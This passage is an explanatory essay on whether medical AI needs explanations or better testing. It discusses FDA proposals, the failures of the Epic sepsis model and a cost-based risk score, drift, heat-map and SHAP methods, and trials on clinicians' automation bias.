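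This objection comes from an industry with an interest in lighter regulation, but it is close to London's position. A list of tasks also lets testers work out how many cases they need for each task. But the list can't cover everything users might ask, and a maker could leave out tasks its device does badly. The FDA would still need to know what the device does when someone asks for help with a task outside the list.

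The Chamber also complains that the paper gives no clear way to place a device on either scale of risk. It accepts the FDA's point that adding "talk to your doctor" to a device's instructions doesn't make them less directive, but it wants positive criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies might classify similar products differently. If the requirements rise sharply at each boundary, companies may also design products to fall just below it. The Chamber wants the FDA to count harm in both directions, since a triage tool can send healthy people to hospital as well as keep sick people at home.

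Lawyers and consultants have raised similar points outside the formal comments. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for *verification* and *validation*, the checks device makers already carry out. Her more basic objection is that makers normally decide in advance what result counts as a pass, and the paper does not explain how to do that for a device whose answers vary. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency also hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative tools count as devices at all.

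In what may be its most consequential proposal, the agency is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitor their devices more closely after launch, Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. Companies might repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, or have clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this kind of trade-off, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. The ethicist Kellie Owens of New York University told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, and says they don't always do so.

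Monitoring can miss a serious decline for months. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a tool on 100,000 patients a year, and clinicians check 20 randomly chosen outputs each week. An update then raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. Over ten weeks, the clinicians would expect to find about six errors among 200 outputs instead of two. If they had agreed to raise the alarm at six errors, they would have only a slightly better than even chance of raising it in that time. Meanwhile, the tool would have given nearly 400 more wrong outputs than at the old error rate. A larger sample would reveal the problem sooner but take more of the clinicians' time.

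Updates are a particular problem when a device relies on another company's model, because that company may change the model without consulting the device maker. Past successes are then weaker evidence of how the device will behave. The FDA suggests that device makers could use the original assessment as a baseline and repeat it after a change. They could rerun a benchmark in a day, but a clinical trial with two years of follow-up might not finish before the developer replaced the model being tested.

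## How do opaque medical tools fail after passing their tests?

A tool can pass a fair test and still fail on patients, because the test covers only the hospitals, the period and the outcome that the testers chose. London would be right that doctors can do without explanations if better tests would have exposed every such failure, but testing alone isn't enough if some faults show up only when people look inside a model.

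### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

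DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to see what they learned. The images of infected patients came from a set of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The others came from a set of 112,120 taken at a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from these two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on images from the first two sources also did badly, although their training images all came from one region and should have been more alike.

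A smaller network and a logistic regression did no better at the new hospitals, so complexity did not explain the drop. Results also did not improve when a Spanish X-ray was counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so the networks probably did not fail just because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

The team then made heat maps for the networks. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the small markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the collections. To check how much the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. In the pair they describe, the swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the infected patient's odds by almost 280.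 Hardly any of 1,000 random swaps of the same size changed the output as much.

The heat maps and swaps identified the problem that the test on X-rays from elsewhere had revealed. The networks were reconstructions, not products that hospitals were using. But DeGrave and colleagues also found a reason to worry about tools that pass an outside test. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If infected patients are more often men at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use sex as a shortcut and keep some of its accuracy. The team therefore wants explanations to be required before such models are used on patients.

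Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a program can separate infected from uninfected patients by that property, the data contain a shortcut. The programs found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can rule out only the properties that developers think to check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more X-rays does not necessarily help. A larger collection may repeat the same difference between infected and uninfected patients' images.

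### Epic's sepsis model at an outside hospital

Epic built and tested its first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. The results below are for an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range.

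| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alarm for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alarm in eight was correct. Doctors had started antibiotics in time for most of the sepsis patients it did catch. It identified 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 alarms.

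Epic disputed the study. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first and had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed. These are reasonable points about how to use the model, but a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the 67% already missed, and it could not have improved the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

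Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Antibiotic orders were among the model's predictors, so the score could rise after a doctor had already ordered them. A test that doesn't establish when the sepsis began could count such a late alarm as a success.

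The model's accuracy varied from place to place, so the Michigan figure did not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known where in that range the model would perform without checking it on its own patients.

Epic's second version is better than the first, although it is harder to understand. For their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at the four health systems. The first had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

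The 2026 study also found a failure that the improved AUC doesn't show. In the first hour of care, the new model can't give a reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers left them out. The alarms caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Staff would also have faced many false alarms. Across the four systems, there would have been between 21 and 35 alarms for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

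### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose which patients with complicated illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care.

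At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, although the algorithm did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that giving equally sick patients equal scores would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

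This happened because the algorithm's maker had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the scores understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors may both have contributed to the lower spending.

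Testing the algorithm at more hospitals would not have exposed the bias if the testers had still used cost as the outcome, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated ten leading algorithms. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. They also knew the algorithm's inputs and target, which makers of proprietary tools seldom share, so they could explain the bias without tracing how the algorithm calculated any score.

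To see how much the choice of target mattered, researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The cost model's high-risk group accounted for 16.5% of total spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model's, so a buyer who judged the models by this measure would have chosen the more biased one.

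The maker confirmed the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then kept the same kind of inputs and the same training process but changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

An audit for bias can miss the same patients that doctors missed if it defines illness by the treatment patients received. Wong and colleagues found no sign that Epic's second sepsis model was disproportionately worse for patients of any race or sex. But their definition of sepsis included only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients would not appear in the audit as missed cases.

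### Changes after the test

A test result can also go out of date because of *drift*, a change in the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work that alters how well a model performs. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of the second sepsis model's alarms were right. If sepsis became half as common there, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 14% would be right. Equipment could matter just as much for a network that reads images. The X-ray networks' answers depended so strongly on the style of a marker that a hospital could have changed them by buying new markers.

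Doctors' reactions to a tool can disguise such changes. Wong and colleagues note that an alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alarm can look correct partly because it went off. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, which suggests the effect was small. A cleaner test would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care.

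Developers update models to keep up with drift, which creates a problem for people who have learned how the old version behaves. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe cases in which an expert can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Hatherley had earlier named this problem *update opacity*.

An update can change which patients a tool gets wrong without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each give 100 wrong yes-or-no answers on the same 1,000 patients, but share only 40 of those mistakes. The update has corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 60 new ones. A doctor who had learned to distrust the tool for patients with kidney disease may now be distrusting it in the wrong cases, and she could not tell this from a report that accuracy is still 90%.

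Epic's change of version shows how easily this could happen. The four health systems in the 2026 study changed only the model that triggered the alarms, not the rest of the procedure. Both versions give scores from 0 to 100, but the same score means different things in each. A score of 6 was high enough for an alarm in the 2021 study, while Michigan would need a threshold of 14 for the second version to catch 60% of cases. Staff may well have known about the switch, but they would still have had to relearn what a given score meant.

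Ferrario and Hatherley think a doctor may not learn what she needs to know about an update. The information may be unrecorded, too technical to help her, or kept in technical documents she has no time to read. Announcing every change would overload her, but without updates the model would drift. They propose that developers set thresholds in advance and tell users about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the tool. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment only for *substantial* modifications, but smaller ones can still change what an output means to its users. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often unexplained updates harm patients.

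A faithful explanation of the new version would not solve this problem by itself, because it covers only the current output. Running both versions on the same past patients would show which answers had changed. Detecting drift requires continually comparing the tool's outputs with what happens to patients.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023, according to a brief from ASTP, the federal office for health information technology (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*; Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Healthcare Dive, citing the brief, reports that 82% of the hospitals using such tools had evaluated them for accuracy, 74% had evaluated them for bias, and 79% had evaluated them after putting them into use.

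*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives lower figures for the same year: 70.7% for accuracy, 56.9% for bias and 58.1% for monitoring after launch. The accuracy and bias figures count only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models, which may explain part of the gap. They still show a rise in testing since 2023, when 62.6% had checked accuracy and 45% had checked bias.

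Hospitals' use of AI has continued to spread. In a 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks and 55% said they used it to help interpret medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals describe their own practice in these surveys, so one that reports testing its AI could have done anything from a careful study to a quick check using the supplier's preferred measure.

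*Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* reports that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to test locally. Small hospitals have fewer staff to run such tests and fewer cases to test on. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would see 40 sepsis cases. If its model caught 24 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. The hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but the pooled figure might hide a problem at one of them.

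### What looking inside would have caught

Looking inside a model is most useful for finding shortcuts, especially those that also work at the hospitals where people test it, but somebody has to recognise the shortcut. Once a heat map had highlighted the markers on the X-rays, it was easy to see that they were irrelevant. Reliance on sharpness is harder to recognise because sharpness is a property of the whole image. A network that relied on it might produce a heat map centred on the lungs, which a radiologist could take as a good sign.

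Anyone who saw antibiotics in a list of the first Epic model's inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just detecting that doctors already suspected it. That is a reason for companies to publish their inputs. But it took patients' outcomes to show that the model missed 67% of cases at Michigan, because nobody could have worked that out from the inputs or even the weights.

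An explanation of the cost algorithm might have reassured people, because it would probably have linked high scores to past spending and serious diagnoses, which look like sensible signs of need. Doctors could spot the error in the pneumonia model because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, but no single input to the cost algorithm was so obviously wrong. To find the bias, someone had to compare the scores with a measure of health that didn't depend on spending. With drift, there may be nothing to find inside the model, because only the patients have changed.

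Requiring explanations before clinical use, as DeGrave and colleagues propose, would therefore add some protection for tools that read images, but it would not have prevented the failures of the sepsis model or the cost algorithm. Testing in varied settings, as London proposes, would probably have exposed the sepsis model's failures before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A trial of the cost algorithm would have exposed its bias only if the researchers had measured patients' health and reported it separately for Black and White patients.

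## Do explanations help clinicians catch a machine's mistakes?

DeGrave and colleagues had time to study their heat maps, form a suspicion about the markers on the X-rays and test it. A doctor on a ward usually sees one explanation for one patient and has a few minutes to decide whether to act on the machine's advice. Supporters of explanations hope the explanation will help her notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice, with and without explanations.

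### What an explanation has to achieve

Suppose that a tool gives right advice with probability p. Clinicians wrongly reject right advice at a rate o, and replace wrong advice with the right answer at a rate c. The clinicians and the tool together are then right with probability

p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

If a tool is right 90% of the time, and clinicians reject 5% of its right advice and correct 30% of its wrong advice, their final decisions will be right 88.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885), which is less often than the tool alone. Among 1,000 patients, the clinicians would correct 30 of the tool's 100 mistakes but introduce 45 new ones.

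Clinicians improve on the tool only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, the share of its mistakes they correct (c) must be more than p/(1 − p) times the share of its right advice they wrongly reject (o). That is nine times for a tool that is right 90% of the time and 49 times for one that is right 98% of the time. With the more accurate tool, clinicians who wrongly rejected 3% of its right advice could not improve on it even if they corrected every mistake. This is one reason people disagree about whether a human check should be compulsory.

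A useful explanation helps clinicians catch more of the tool's mistakes (raises c) without leading them to reject more of its correct advice (raising o). But an explanation can also improve overall accuracy just by making clinicians more willing to accept advice. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, cutting o from 5% to 2% and c from 30% to 20% would raise the team's accuracy from 0.885 to 0.902, even though clinicians would catch fewer mistakes. A study that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people notice errors.

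### How programs produce heat maps and feature scores

The most common heat maps in medical imaging are *saliency maps*. To produce one, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter or darker. It then colours each pixel by the size of that change.

Other methods work with almost any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes two of the best known. One is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). In a typical version, a program makes many altered copies of a scan, each with some patches greyed out, and runs the opaque model on all of them. It then fits a simple equation that predicts the model's output for each copy based on which patches were visible. The patches with the largest weights in that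 equation are the explanation.

The other is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction among the patient's features. Suppose a model's average estimate of the risk of death is 10%, and its estimate for an old woman who is breathing fast is 30%. Her age alone would raise the estimate to 16%, and her breathing rate alone would raise it to 14%. Age accounts for 6 points if SHAP adds it first and 16 points if SHAP adds it second, so it gets the average, 11 points. Breathing rate gets 9 by the same reasoning. The two scores add up to the 20-point difference, but they don't show a doctor that half of the increase comes from the combination of old age and fast breathing.

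These methods can misidentify what a model relied on. A saliency map shows only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. If a network is already almost certain of its answer, a slight change to the decisive part of the scan may have little effect on the output, and the map will leave that part dark. A SHAP program estimates a prediction without some feature by replacing that feature's value, often with one from another patient. The result may be a combination of measurements that no real patient could have, and the model's output for it may mean very little.

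Some explanations hardly depend on the model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. An untrained network has learned nothing about disease, so a heat map that seems to show it relying on the lungs must be misleading.

The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts. Such a map can be accurate, since the network may have relied on the pen mark. A map is more dangerous when it highlights the tumour but the network relied on something else, because the doctor has no reason to doubt it.

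### The case against relying on explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not strictly require explanations for opaque medical tools. They object to post hoc explanations but not to interpretable models. They think post hoc explanations give doctors only "ersatz understanding". A doctor feels she understands the tool better, but the reasons she has read may have nothing to do with its output. She may also fit those reasons into a story she already believed and become overconfident.

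Babic and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable. If a few pixels of a scan change, the explanation may change greatly, and even experts may be unable to say why. A strict requirement for explanations could also reduce accuracy, because developers might have to abandon complex models of images or genetic data that no simple explanation fits well. They would rather have regulators examine how a tool performs when its intended users work with it, and require clinical trials for at least some riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor could then see how far a patient's estimated risk would fall if her blood pressure were normal, without relying on a second model.

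Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in the same year, objected like Rudin that a heat map doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area. If the map covers part of a lung and the edge of the heart, the model may have relied on fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would use. Doctors are likely to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have looked for themselves. The three researchers recommended thorough testing, including external validation, as a more direct way to make tools safe.

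Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, share Rudin's premise that a post hoc explanation can't match its model completely. They conclude that every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is too strong if it is meant to rule out all practical use, because researchers can test how faithful an explanation is, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. A method that correctly identified the most influential part of a scan nine times in ten could still be useful to a doctor who knew that figure.

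A doctor can also misread a perfectly faithful explanation, so nobody can settle the matter by examining the methods alone.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence gives good reason to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

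When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Over the last 40 mammograms, 70% of the suggestions were right, and weighting the rates accordingly gives an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group would have done as well as someone who copied every suggestion. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can affect even specialists, though a hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that made so many errors.

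These radiologists had no explanations that might have warned them. In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heat maps as explanations of the advice.

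Without AI, 73.0% of diagnoses were correct. The table shows how far accuracy rose or fell, in percentage points.

| Source of advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes models whose heat maps should have revealed their bias. One model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

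When the advice was biased, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have had no benefit, or they may have undone more than half of the damage from the biased advice, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

Unfaithful explanations can't easily account for this result, because the maps did highlight the irrelevant features. Jabbour thinks clinicians have difficulty because they must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who doesn't know that a network can estimate age from bones may see a bright patch on the spine and not realise that the model could be using the patient's age.

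On these figures, biased advice would cancel out the benefit of ordinary advice if it affected about a fifth of patients when clinicians saw no heat maps, or a third when they did. Even if it affected far fewer, the harm would fall on the same kind of patient each time, in this example people over 80.

Smaller studies also found that most of the benefit came from the AI's advice rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it examined as having a low risk of bias.

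Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The further improvement with explanations could easily be due to chance, and some clinicians did worse with them, although confidence rose slightly overall. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates. They were estimating by eye, which they don't normally do, and they all went through the three stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

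The network in this study worked much like the prototype networks from Rudin's group. It showed clinicians the parts of training images that it had matched, rather than an ordinary heat map added by a second method. So an explanation built into the model can also fail to help. One participant found the explanations "very confusing", while others thought they helped. The clinicians who called them helpful tended to be those who improved, but neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have known in advance which of its staff should see the explanations.

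### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model's reasons are easier to read than a heat map, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

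Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that training did not protect these doctors from bad advice. It doesn't show whether written reasons made the errors harder to notice, because the researchers didn't compare advice with and without reasons.

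*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different forms of AI advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, in one of three forms: a brief answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

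Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given brief answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice do not fit that conclusion well. The ranges in the table reflect whether the text accompanying a diagnosis was itself correct.

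| Form of advice | Model's accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. They did better with step-by-step reasoning partly because the model was right more often when it reasoned in steps, and partly because they accepted more of its right advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three forms, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped. The estimate of how often radiologists followed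 wrong advice is also imprecise, because the model made only four mistakes in 20 cases when it reasoned in steps.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse, even though such lists are meant to stop doctors from settling on one idea too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. But the model alone was 80% accurate, more than any group of radiologists. By the formula, the step-by-step group must therefore have reached the right diagnosis in at most about 37% of the cases that the model got wrong. Many of them seem to have noticed errors that they couldn't correct. Noticing an error could still protect a patient if the doctor then ordered another test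 or asked a colleague.

### Replies in defence of explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but think they can still be useful. Like Peters, they compare these explanations with those of human experts, which doctors rely on even though such explanations can also be biased or inspire too much confidence. The comparison is limited because a doctor can question a colleague.

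Their best evidence is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the output of an opaque model. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so both rates in the formula improved.

The task may explain why this result differs from Jabbour's. A lesion is in a particular place, so a heat map shows a radiologist where to look, and she can then judge the spot for herself. To notice a bias about age, which has no location in the image, a clinician must work out why the network responded to bones. If this is right, heat maps should be more useful for checking individual findings than for exposing a biased model. Expertise could also explain some of the difference, because Senoner's participants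 were specialists in reading images and most of Jabbour's were not.

Other evidence in favour of explanations is mixed. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) describes a study of genetic syndromes in which participants who saw explanations lost more confidence after wrong predictions and gained more after right ones. This is the ideal pattern, but the figures were too imprecise to rely on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, mentions one in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance or related biases in three of the 11 studies that reported well-placed trust, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

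Some apparently favourable studies could not have detected such problems. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), all the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the tool would have improved their accuracy.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also suggest ways to reduce automation bias. Developers could require doctors to record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the AI's advice. Either step might help doctors catch more errors, but it might also make them more attached to their first idea. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A delay could therefore raise both c and o, and with an accurate tool even a small rise in o may cancel the benefit of a higher c.

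These defenders claim only that explanations help under some conditions, which is consistent with Jabbour's result and with the small gains among neurosurgeons and sonographers. But the claim gives hospitals little guidance until someone identifies those conditions.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, make a narrower argument for transparency. They think doctors should be able to treat a model somewhat like a colleague who gives reasons, and revise their own views if the reasons are good. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic predisposition she had overlooked, and changes her plan. They admit that she could have reached the same result by deferring to an opaque model, but she would have learned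 nothing to use with her next patient.

Lim and colleagues regard critical engagement as one advantage among others, which greater accuracy might outweigh. They apply their argument only to interpretable models and to post hoc explanations that match the model very closely, so they can accept most of the bad results for heat maps as coming from explanations too crude to provide reasons. Jabbour's experiment is harder for them to dismiss, because its maps contained a strong reason for doubt and many clinicians failed to use it. The sonographers could also see the comparisons their model relied on, but gained little on average.

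Their example also depends less on faithfulness than they suggest, because the doctor has confirmed the predisposition herself, just as she could look up a potassium level that a language model cited. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to reject advice. If the stated reason is bad and the model relied on it, she has grounds to distrust the output. If the model relied on something sound instead, she may reject good advice because of a bad explanation, which raises o.

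These experiments tested how clinicians decided with a tool's help. They did not measure whether clinicians became better doctors, which is the benefit Lim and colleagues care about most. To find out, researchers could give some clinicians a transparent tool and others an opaque one for several months, then have both groups diagnose new patients without a tool.

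## Must a human make the final medical decision?

Hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge of an AI tool, partly because they expect the doctor to catch its mistakes. In experiments where the AI gave wrong advice, doctors often missed the error, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. Many doctors, patients and lawmakers still want a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high, and to be able to explain that decision. Accuracy is one of their reasons, but some of the others would apply even if the AI made fewer mistakes than the doctor.

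### Reasons to keep a doctor in charge

A good medical decision depends on what the patient wants as well as on the facts. Suppose a blood thinner would cut a woman's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raise her risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. Among 100 patients like her, three fewer would have a stroke each year and two more would have a serious bleed. The drug makes sense for her if she thinks a bleed is less than one and a half times as bad as a stroke. A model can estimate the risks, but she has to make that comparison. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society took a similar view in August 2026, holding doctors ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

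This argument shows that the patient must have a say, but not that a doctor must decide. A program could ask the patient how she feels about strokes and bleeds, and a busy doctor may forget to. The doctor's advantage is that she may notice when a patient has misunderstood the question or is giving the answer her family wants.

Supporters of human judgement also point to unusual cases. In a commentary for Advisory Board (2026), Jolene Ackerson recalls her work as a physician assistant in neurological intensive care. More than once, the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but she felt that something was wrong and acted on it. She believes the outcome would have been different if she had relied on the data alone.

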